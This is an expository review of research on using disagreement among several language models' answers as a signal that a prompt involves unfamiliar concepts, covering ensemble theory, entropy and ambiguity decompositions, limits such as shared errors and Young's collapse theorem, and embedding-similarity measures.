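# Disagreement among Language Models as a Signal of Uncertainty about Unfamiliar Inputs

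## What is the idea, and what counts as a novel input?

Cross-model disagreement is the difference in meaning between several language models' answers to the same prompt. Researchers study it as a warning sign that the prompt may be unfamiliar to the models. A language model usually produces fluent text whether or not its training covered the subject, so a single answer gives a reader little evidence of whether it did.

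Suppose a user asks five models from different companies what "nuclear chemistry" means. All five will give much the same account in different words. The user then asks about "entermolecule chemistry", a field that does not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) made up the term in *PhantomBench* by splicing "enteric" to "macromolecule" and replacing "nuclear" with the result. One model may reply that it does not know the term. Another may describe it as the study of molecules in the gut, and a third as the study of forces between molecules.

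The hypothesis is that language models give similar answers about subjects they know and more varied answers about subjects they don't. Nuclear chemistry has roughly one correct account, but models asked about a field that nobody has ever practised could give many different plausible ones. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, compare the idea to Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ.

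Models do invent meanings for concepts that don't exist. Six small open models gave a substantive answer to 33.4% of Jung and Gonen's questions about what a nonexistent concept means, but to only 16.2% of the questions that asked whether it exists. On invented technical terms, Gemma 3 12B supplied a meaning 87% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 9% of the time. Jung and Gonen recorded only whether a model declined to answer, so their figures don't show whether two models that both invent a definition invent the same one. If they often do, the hypothesis fails in the cases where a user would need it.

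### How answers gather or scatter

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, then draws the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and when it is 1, the model picks each token with the probability it computed.

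In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain the consequence with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentioned Messi often will put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread thinly over many professions, and the one drawn is likely to be wrong. In a made-up example where "footballer" has probability 0.95, five separate draws all produce it about 77% of the time. If ten professions have probability 0.1 each, all five draws match about once in ten thousand attempts.

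The arithmetic extends to two models. If one model gives answer a with probability p(a) and the other gives it with probability q(a), the chance that their answers match is the sum of p(a) × q(a) over all possible answers. Two models that each put 0.95 on "footballer" match at least 90% of the time. If one puts 0.95 on "footballer" and the other puts 0.95 on "carpenter", they match less than 10% of the time, even though each model usually repeats its own answer. If both put 0.95 on "carpenter", they again match at least 90% of the time, but both are wrong about Messi. The main difficulty with the approach is that the formula measures only whether the models agree, not whether they are correct.

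Longer descriptions rarely match word for word, so researchers compare their meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure semantic similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common.

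### Two sorts of uncertainty, and a way to score them

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. The boundary between them depends on what information is available. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that somebody who knew a coin's full physical state could predict how it lands better than chance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise call the split a modelling convention and not a property of the data. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in a model's output. If a prompt asks about John Smith, the probabilities may be flat because the model has no information about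 the man, or because there are thousands of John Smiths and the prompt does not pick one out.

For language models, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty by within-model variation, which is how much one model's repeated answers to the same prompt differ. It treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the choice of model. To estimate this, it uses an ensemble, a set of models whose answers to the same input are compared or combined. It takes the average difference between the chosen model's answers and the ensemble's, then subtracts the within-model variation. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is a user's ignorance of which model to trust, which is related to but different from a model's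 ignorance of a subject such as chemistry.

Researchers usually evaluate uncertainty scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right ones have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers can also compute AUROC for unfamiliar against familiar inputs, and the same disagreement score may do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

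### Four kinds of novel input

Unfamiliar inputs involve concepts that are absent from a model's training data or very rare in it. Four kinds of input fit this description, and there is little reason to expect models to behave the same way on all of them.

Nonexistent concepts are the easiest to study, because any description of one is invented. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 by recombining pieces of real terms and names, and kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a public text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Chat products that search the web before answering often correctly decline to describe such concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. Jung and Gonen argue that the problem remains for models that cannot search, for instance for privacy reasons.

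Unlike invented concepts, rare ones have a correct description, which some member of an ensemble may have learned. Jung and Gonen counted a concept as rare if it had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and as common if it had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, refusal rates for nonexistent concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) and much more weakly with those for common ones (0.322). Invented terms therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for rare ones in studying refusals, but this result doesn't show whether the content of the answers varies in the same way.

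Concepts that arose after training are new only relative to a particular model. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 dated Korean neologisms, such as *gapbunssa*, which takes one syllable from each of three words and means a sudden awkward silence. Given the word alone, 13 commercial models correctly defined on average 34.7% of the words that predated the end of their training data and 11.1% of those that came later. The cutoff is not a sharp boundary, though. The five models that Kim and colleagues followed year by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year, presumably because little text about a word exists when it is new. A word that spread in 2024 is new to GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, but may be familiar to Claude Sonnet 5, whose data run to January 2026. An ensemble of those two models could disagree about the word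 even though one of them can define it correctly.

New combinations of known parts are an unusual kind of novel input, because the parts may reveal the meaning. In earlier experiments, people interpreted the unfamiliar phrases "stew skillet" and "swamp squash" very consistently, and *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (2022) found that GPT-3's interpretations of new compounds closely matched people's. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (2023) treats interpreting rare or new compounds by analogy with familiar ones as a separate task. For example, anyone who knows what a chocolate bunny is can work out what a chocolate crocodile is.

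The categories overlap. One of Jung and Gonen's nonexistent terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real condition. A model that answers "a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" has made a sensible inference, yet under the benchmark's rule, that answer counts as a hallucination. Five models might well agree on it, and it would be odd to call their agreement a failure.

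### Error, ignorance and novelty

A disagreement score might indicate that an answer is wrong, that the models lack the relevant knowledge, or that the input is new to them. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these possibilities, but simple cases show that they differ.

A model can be wrong about inputs that are not novel. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether pi, one of the most famous numbers, is smaller than 3.2, and it consistently answered incorrectly. A model can also give a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. In another of their examples, a model repeatedly answers that 3691 is not prime, but answers that it is prime when the question is worded slightly differently.

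In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) devised a procedure for drawing this last distinction. They first asked a model factual questions directly. Where it consistently failed, they attributed its errors to lack of knowledge. Where it consistently succeeded, they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and looked for new errors. As a check, they adjusted the model's internal activations towards correct answers, which should help only if the model has the knowledge. This removed up to 22% of the errors made despite knowledge and less than 8% of the others. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge came with high certainty.

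A model can also be right about something new, as GPT-3 was with new compounds. Context helps too. When Kim and colleagues supplied one sentence that used the word, models gave exact definitions for 25.8% of the post-cutoff words they had previously failed to define. A model that replies "I do not know this term" to a question about entermolecule chemistry lacks knowledge and faces a new input, but makes no error.

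So an experiment on trivia questions provides evidence about errors, but little direct evidence about novelty. If five models agree on what a stew skillet is, their agreement correctly indicates that the answer is sound, but a user relying on disagreement to detect unfamiliar phrases would miss this one.

### From committees to second opinions

The idea predates language models. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed in *Query by Committee* that a learning program choose its own training examples by asking about the inputs on which a committee of learners disagrees most. Their simplest illustration is a game in which a teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. If the answers so far place the secret between 0.4 and 0.6, each committee member guesses a random number in that interval. All members then agree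 that 0.2 is too low and 0.9 is too high, and they can disagree only about numbers between 0.4 and 0.6. A question that divides a large committee evenly cuts the interval roughly in half and yields close to one bit of information. The expected error then falls exponentially with the number of questions, while with randomly chosen examples it falls much more slowly, as an inverse power.

In this game, disagreement always implies ignorance because the members are drawn at random from everything that fits all the data. Commercial language models aren't guaranteed to meet this condition, so disagreement among them doesn't necessarily imply ignorance.

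Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, applied the approach to modern neural networks. They trained several copies of one network on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaged the predictions. One test used networks trained to read handwritten digits. When shown letters instead, the ensemble became less confident as they added networks, which is the desired response to an unseen class. The exception was the letter "I", on which the members agreed most. It was a novel input, but it looks like a 1, and this resemblance misled every member in the same way.

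Training a large language model several times is too expensive for most purposes, so researchers began sampling repeatedly from one model instead. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, drew 20 more samples for each at temperature 1, and marked a sentence as suspect if the other samples did not support it. This method requires only the model's text. Semantic entropy, which also uses repeated sampling, measures how widely the answers are spread across distinct meanings.

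Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it makes every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers share one meaning, they are wrong nearly half the time. Better statistics on the same samples will not solve this problem either. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to extract as much information as possible from comparisons among one model's answers, and found that existing methods already came close to its performance. When they added answers from a second model, the achievable performance rose, sometimes even when the second model was weaker. In the example of 3691, a second model answers that the number is prime.

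Researchers disagree about when to consult a second model. Xue and colleagues do so only when a model's repeated answers are moderately consistent, which saves computation but leaves the most consistent answers unchecked. Hamidieh and colleagues think those answers should have priority. Among the 5% of cases with the least within-model variation, they found clearly more cross-model disagreement on wrong answers than on right ones, so a rule that skips those cases misses confident errors that a comparison with other models could have caught. Their evidence on this point looks stronger, at least where accuracy matters more than saving computation.

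Hamidieh and colleagues used an ensemble of five models of similar size from different companies: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The companies use different data pipelines and training methods, so their models may make different mistakes, whereas slightly altered copies of a single model would mostly repeat the same ones. The researchers acknowledge that similar training data can still lead models from different companies to the same wrong answer.

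## When does disagreement imply ignorance?

If a question has a single right answer, disagreement among models proves that at least one of them is wrong. Inferring ignorance from disagreement requires stronger assumptions about where the models came from, which language models from different companies only partly meet.

### Splitting uncertainty into two terms

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. If the model gives answer y the probability p(y), its entropy in bits is the sum of −p(y) × log₂ p(y) over all answers. The entropy is 0 bits if the model puts all its probability on one answer, and 1 bit if it splits its probability evenly between two.

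The standard decomposition, which Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, writes out for neural networks, applies entropy to several models at once:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement

To see where the last term comes from, suppose that somebody picks one of the models at random and reads out its answer. A listener who doesn't know which model it was faces the entropy of the averaged prediction. A listener who does know faces, on average, only the models' own entropy. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is the number of bits that the model's identity reveals about the answer. With M models, predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, subtracting one entropy from the other leaves

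disagreement = (1/M) × the sum, over all models i and answers y, of pᵢ(y) × log₂(pᵢ(y) / p̄(y))

Disagreement is how far the models' predictions lie from their average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models make the same prediction. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

The table works this out for two models that choose between two meanings of a term.

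| Probability that each model gives to the first meaning | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 95% and 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 100% and 100%, and the first meaning is wrong | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Disagreement is zero in two rows where the models haven't learned the term's meaning. Two models at 50/50 may have learned nothing about the term, but their predictions are identical, so the decomposition counts all their uncertainty as average entropy. Two models that put all their probability on the same wrong meaning get zero in every column, as they would if the meaning were right.

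In the 50/50 row, one answer drawn from each model will differ half of the time, even though the disagreement term is zero. Comparing single answers therefore captures both disagreement between models and variation within each model. Besides their epistemic score, Hamidieh and colleagues use a total score that includes within-model variation, and this score would flag the 50/50 case.

### What a difference between two answers proves

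When a question has exactly one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. So if one model errs on a share a of such questions and the other on a share b, they disagree on at most a + b of them. This bound requires no assumptions about probability.

Suppose two models differ on 30% of the questions. Their error rates then add up to at least 30%, so the worse model errs on at least 15%. If they never differ, we can't infer a minimum error rate, because both may always be right or always give the same wrong answer. With more models, the same reasoning gives a minimum number of wrong answers to a single question. If five models give five different answers, at least four are wrong.

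*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry and uses it to monitor language models that grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible set of correct grades would put every grader at or above it. If none would, at least one grader falls short, and the user can learn this without knowing any of the correct grades. The method needs a fixed list of possible grades, so it can check graders but not written definitions.

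The guarantee holds only when a question has a single right answer. If two models are asked about John Smith, they can describe two different men and both be right. The guarantee also concerns only error, and a model can make an error without being ignorant, as in the example of the prime number 3691.

When two models invent definitions for a concept that doesn't exist, both definitions are wrong even if they match. Comparing them warns the user only when they differ, and a match gives false reassurance.

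### Errors that every model shares

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact relation between disagreement and error for models that predict numbers. They call the members' average squared distance from the ensemble's mean prediction the ambiguity, and they show that

squared error of the mean prediction = average squared error of the members − ambiguity

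*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the full proof, which takes a few lines of algebra. Each member's error equals the error of the mean minus the member's own deviation from the mean. Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero over the members because their deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the remaining terms gives the formula.

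Suppose two models predict 4 and 6. Their mean is 5 and the ambiguity is 1. If the truth is 5, each model has a squared error of 1, and the ensemble's squared error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the truth is 9, the models have squared errors of 25 and 9, which average 17, and the ensemble's squared error is 17 − 1 = 16. The ambiguity is the same in both cases because it depends only on how far apart the predictions are, so an error that the models share does not change it.

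An ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so its members' average squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. Large disagreement therefore guarantees large average error, which is the numerical counterpart of the bound for questions with one right answer. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that large average error does not guarantee large disagreement. They add that strongly biased networks compute very similar functions and so agree even on inputs outside their training data. For such networks, disagreement may not be a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar.

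Disagreement was still useful in their experiment. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave, adding training examples one at a time. When they chose each new example as the input with the largest ambiguity among 800 random candidates, the ensemble had significantly smaller errors than when they chose at random. In that problem, the inputs where the networks disagreed were mostly the ones they got wrong.

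The formula does not depend on how the models were produced. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that it is the usual split of error into bias and variance, taken over a fixed set of trained models instead of over all possible training sets. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to a team of AI forecasters and points to versions for other measures of error, including the logarithmic score. The formula would therefore apply to any five commercial models whose outputs could be scored in this way, although measuring the bias would still require the correct answers.

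### Models as draws from a posterior

None of these results is about ignorance. The usual way to link disagreement to ignorance is Bayesian. A posterior weights each model under consideration by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. If the data settle a question, nearly all the weight falls on models that give the same answer; otherwise, models with different answers keep substantial weight.

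The disagreement term is a sensible measure of ignorance when the members of an ensemble are random draws from the posterior, because it then estimates how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. The committee in the number-guessing game meets this condition exactly.

Separately trained neural networks are only approximately samples from a common posterior. Kirsch gives three reasons to think the approximation is close: random starting weights lead the networks to different solutions, randomness in training adds variety, and a common penalty on large weights acts as a prior. These arguments concern networks that share an architecture and training data. Google and Mistral didn't draw their models from a common posterior, and it isn't obvious what that posterior would be.

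Hamidieh and colleagues get round this with a different assumption. They compare a model with an ideal one whose answers follow the true distribution of responses. Since nobody has the ideal model, they replace it with a collection whose average is supposed to equal that distribution. They ask three things of the collection:

- It should cover distinct but plausible interpretations of the prompt.
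- Its members should not be near-copies of one another.
- Each model should have a weight that matches its credibility, so equal weights are suitable only for models of similar quality.

They argue that their five models meet all three.

The assumption about the average is very strong because it rules out shared errors. If every model in the collection is certain of the same wrong meaning, so is the average, and it does not equal the true distribution. A user cannot check the assumption without already knowing the right answers. It probably fails fairly often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found models from different companies confidently choosing the same wrong options, and in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) three models agreed with each other more than with human graders.

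### How disagreement can vanish

Even when the members come from one well-defined training process, their disagreement may shrink for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Kirsch demonstrates this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. He grouped them into teams, from 24 teams of one to two teams of twelve, and measured how much the teams' averaged predictions disagreed about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Larger teams disagreed less, and the AUROC for telling the unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones slowly fell as team size grew.

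This happens because each team's prediction is an average over random draws, and these averages all approach the same value as teams grow. The total disagreement among the 24 classifiers is exactly the sum of the disagreement between teams and the disagreement within them. As teams grow, more of the total is within teams, where comparing team averages cannot detect it.

Kirsch suspects that a single large network behaves like such a team. He trained ensembles of ten networks to read handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Disagreement was higher on pictures of clothing than on digits, but the gap narrowed from 0.188 at the base width to 0.100 at 128 times that width. He also extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network by switching off different parts of it, and their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. He notes that this fits his explanation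 without proving it.

In the same experiment, the AUROC for detecting clothing by disagreement rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848, even as the gap shrank. Unfamiliar pictures still generally produced more disagreement than familiar ones, though the scores were closer together. However, Kirsch cites earlier work in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 became clearly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Even where detection doesn't get worse, a warning threshold chosen for small models may be far too high for large ones.

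Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question what the disagreement of such networks measures. They analysed simplified networks with more adjustable weights than training examples and proved that the average of infinitely many such networks equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide one. The variance among the members then indicates how far a network of limited width is likely to be from the infinitely wide one, and so how much a bigger model would change the answer. That may have little to do with whether the training data covered the subject.

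#### Young's theorem

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the answer and some hidden fact J, given the training data. This is how much learning J would reduce uncertainty about the answer.

In his main example, J is the result of a fair coin toss. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are random and unrelated to J, and the test question comes from another, where the label is J. The epistemic uncertainty therefore stays at 1 bit however many training examples one collects from the first region, but a single example from the test region removes it completely. This conflicts with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, unless one specifies which data. The same is largely true of unfamiliar words.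 A million more pages that never mention *gapbunssa* would teach a model little about it, while one good definition would be enough.

Young then proves that an ensemble's disagreement can fall to zero while this uncertainty stays where it is. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The class of possible predictors contains the best prediction that the data permit, and that prediction alone minimises the expected logarithmic loss.
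2. With enough training, every network approaches this best prediction, whatever its random seed (the number that fixes its starting weights and other random choices).
3. The disagreement measure is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all the members make the same prediction.

The proof is short. If all the networks approach the same prediction, their disagreement approaches zero. In the coin example, the best prediction is 50/50, so good training makes every network predict 50/50 and removes the disagreement that would have revealed the ignorance. In a true sample from the posterior, half the members would predict heads and the other half tails.

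Young tested this with a noisy version of the example, in which the answer matches J 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is then 0.3681 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). He trained ensembles of eight small networks on a stream of simulated tasks, each with its own coin. Their disagreement was already too low after 10 training steps, at 0.231 nats, and fell to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true uncertainty stayed the same.

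However, the networks' ignorance is still detectable. A network that predicts 50/50 gives different answers when sampled repeatedly, so within-model variation is at its maximum. The decomposition misclassifies all of this epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, but a user who wants only a warning could look at total uncertainty. The theorem is a much bigger problem for methods that discard within-model variation and treat the remainder as a measure of ignorance.

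Young's other main result concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and training leaves part of the random starting weights unchanged. The variance of an ensemble's predictions for a test input is α² × d², where α is the scale of the starting weights and d is the length of the part of the input that lies in directions no training example covers. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct Bayesian variance is τ² × d². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct value, and engineers choose α for reasons other than estimating uncertainty. In tests with 256 models, the observed variance differed from α² × d² by a median of 1.9%.

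Young presents this as a failure, and it is one for estimating how uncertain a model should be. It matters less for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The factor is the same for every test input, so in this setting disagreement still ranks inputs correctly by how far they depart from the training data, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

### Models with different data and different makers

Young's theorem concerns networks that differ only in their random seeds and share a single best prediction. It doesn't apply as it stands to models from different companies, because their training data differ and the best prediction given one company's data may not be the best given another's. Disagreement among these models therefore need not vanish.

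How much this helps probably depends on where the data differ. If one company's data cover a new term and another's do not, the models' best predictions differ, and disagreement correctly indicates that some model lacks the knowledge. If nobody's data cover it, each model must rely on the parts of the word and the meanings of similar terms, which are mostly the same across large text collections. Two well-trained models could then make nearly the same guess or hedge in a similar way, so something like Young's collapse could return for exactly the inputs that are new to all the models.

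*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) tries to measure how much uncertainty an ensemble misses when its members share their training data. Jain and Bates retrained networks on randomly reweighted versions of a dataset, with several random seeds for each version, to separate the epistemic uncertainty due to the data from that due to the seed. An ordinary ensemble captures only the part due to the seed, but this was the larger part across their image and other classification tasks. They offer this as the reason ensembles work well in practice.

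Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, are less optimistic. On an artificial problem with unlimited data, they trained networks on 20 independent datasets with 10 random seeds each. A ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset showed clearly less variation than this full set. Reweighting one dataset, as Jain and Bates do, also underestimated the variation, because it cannot supply examples that the dataset never contained. An ensemble of models from different companies has an advantage here, because its members learned from different collections of text.

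The larger objection of Jiménez and colleagues is about bias, and different data don't answer it. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- the model class may be unable to represent the truth;
- training may pull the average model away from the best one in its class;
- a different sample of data would have given a different model;
- so would a different random seed;
- and the test inputs may come from a different distribution than the training data.

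An ensemble can reveal variation due to the sample or the seed. It cannot reveal that the average model is in the wrong place.

Their artificial problem includes a region where the true function is hard to learn and the data contain almost no noise. The ensemble got the function wrong there, but its members agreed, so estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. Each network also fit its own error as noise in the data, so estimated aleatoric uncertainty was too high. Someone who trusted these estimates would conclude that the function's output was inherently unpredictable, when in fact the models had failed to learn it.

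Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This is good advice about shared bias, but disagreement can also overstate uncertainty. In Young's linear models, large starting weights can produce any amount of disagreement, even when no uncertainty remains. Disagreement between language models can likewise come from habits unrelated to the subject.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tests whether missing knowledge explains why actual language models disagree. If it does, models should tend to get questions that need the same piece of knowledge right or wrong together. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and looked for groups of questions that showed this pattern more strongly than the models' general skill would explain.

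The strongest pattern came from the answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter of the correct answer (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of the pattern was due to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When he counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements, the remaining pattern had borderline statistical significance and depended on a few models, including pairs of near-duplicates.

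The models may still share some gaps. In simulations, the test detected a second skill as strong as general ability more than 90% of the time, but one half as strong only about a fifth of the time, so it could easily have missed moderate gaps. Even so, the result shows that researchers need to rule out more ordinary explanations before they read disagreement as missing knowledge. Disagreement can also be useful without that interpretation. In the same study, comparing Qwen2.5-7B's answers with those of two larger models identified its errors better than comparing 100 of its own repeated answers.

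## How is disagreement between written descriptions measured?

The formulas in the previous section need a fixed list of answers and the probability each model gives each answer. Descriptions of a concept come with neither, and a commercial service may return only the text. Researchers have four main alternatives: averaging similarity scores, grouping answers by meaning, using one model to score another model's text, and comparing descriptions claim by claim.

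### Averaging similarity

The simplest measure compares one answer from the model under test with several from a second model. Zhang and colleagues check the tested model's answer for consistency with each of the others and average the results. In a fuller version, they also ask the second model reworded versions of the question.

An average like this mixes disagreement between models with variation within each, which Hamidieh and colleagues try to separate. Call the model under test the target. They define

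total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the target's answers and other models' answers

aleatoric uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among the target's own answers

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

The last line is the same as self-similarity minus cross-model similarity. They measure similarity as the cosine between embeddings.

Suppose the target defines a term as A 60% of the time and as B 40%, while a second model always defines it as A. Similarity is 1 if two answers give the same meaning and 0 if they don't. Two of the target's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so aleatoric uncertainty is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The target matches the second model 60% of the time, so total uncertainty is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The epistemic score is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08.

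A negative score means that the target's answers resemble the other model's answers more than they resemble each other. This happens when the other model is more consistent than the target and has the same most common answer. The two models can still disagree often, as in the example, where they differ in 40% of comparisons.

The appendix to Hamidieh and colleagues' paper shows where the negative values come from. A standard measure of the squared distance between two models' answers, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

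target's self-similarity + other model's self-similarity − 2 × cross-model similarity

This quantity is never negative, and in the example it is 0.52 + 1 − 1.20 = 0.32. The epistemic score includes only the target's side, 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08, and leaves out the other model's side, 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the second model were the target, the same answers would give an epistemic score of 0.40.

A score of zero can also occur when the two models' answers differ. If the target divides its answers evenly between A and B and the second model always gives A, self-similarity and cross-model similarity are both 0.50, so the score is zero. Hamidieh and colleagues' proof that a zero score implies identical answer distributions requires both models to be equally self-consistent, though they omit this condition at one point when stating the result. A low epistemic score is therefore reassuring only if total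 uncertainty is also low.

The formula they print for estimating these quantities also has a flaw. It averages over all n² pairs of the target's n answers, including the n pairs that match an answer with itself and always score 1. On average this multiplies aleatoric uncertainty by (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten answers and 0.5 for two. The epistemic score rises by the same amount that the aleatoric score falls. With two answers per model, the example's aleatoric score falls to 0.24 on average and its epistemic score rises from −0.08 to +0.16.

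Hamidieh and colleagues used two answers per model in several of their main comparisons. If their code follows the printed formula, the epistemic scores in those comparisons include half of the within-model variation. Leaving out the self-comparisons would fix this.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, use a different split, designed for measuring diversity, that never gives negative scores. Take equally many answers from each model and pool them. Then

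average dissimilarity in the pool = average dissimilarity within models + spread between models

The last term is the average squared distance between each model's mean embedding and the mean of all the models, so it is the text equivalent of Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity. In the example, 0.32 = 0.24 + 0.08. This score describes the whole group of models, so it doesn't depend on which one is the target.

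Small samples also distort the spread, because the models' mean embeddings differ by chance. Two identical models that split their answers 60/40 should have a spread of zero, but with two answers from each, the spread averages 0.12.

### The similarity floor

In practice, two answers to the same prompt rarely have a similarity score close to 0. They share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they look alike even when they express different ideas. This baseline similarity is the similarity floor. A dispute about whether language models all write the same things shows how high the floor can be.

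Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2.

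One study concluded that different models independently arrive at similar ideas and vary mainly in phrasing. In one example, two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

If models converge whenever they have room to differ, they may well also converge on the meanings they invent for unfamiliar concepts, which would make those concepts harder to detect by disagreement. In the larger collection from which the requests came, 23.6% of open-ended requests asked for an explanation of a concept.

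#### A fairer baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of these models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. They confirmed that answers to different requests have a median similarity of about 0.11, and that only about one such pair in 2,000 scores above 0.8. But they argue that these pairs are a poor basis for comparison. One of their examples pairs a blurb for a made-up religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to the same request will be more alike than that simply because they stay on topic.

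They wanted to compare answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They found such pairs in two ways. For 50 requests, they used clustering algorithms to group the answers' embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. The median similarity was 0.723. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 assigned each of 100 answers per request to one core idea. Answers assigned to different ideas had a median similarity of 0.703.

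The labelled result is stronger evidence, because the clustering method uses the same embeddings to decide which answers differ and to measure how much they differ. Fifteen requests is a small sample, but the two figures are believable because they match closely.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
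| Different ideas, by Claude Fable 5's labels | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore almost no evidence of whether two answers share an idea. However, Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Their pairs are repeated answers by the same model, sampled with a method meant to increase variety. The higher rate is thus better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models agree.

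The content of the answers gives more direct evidence of agreement. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and described two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. (The current version of their paper describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a stronger wording, which Jiang and colleagues seem to have revised.) Of the 2,150 metaphors that Claude Fable 5 labelled, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

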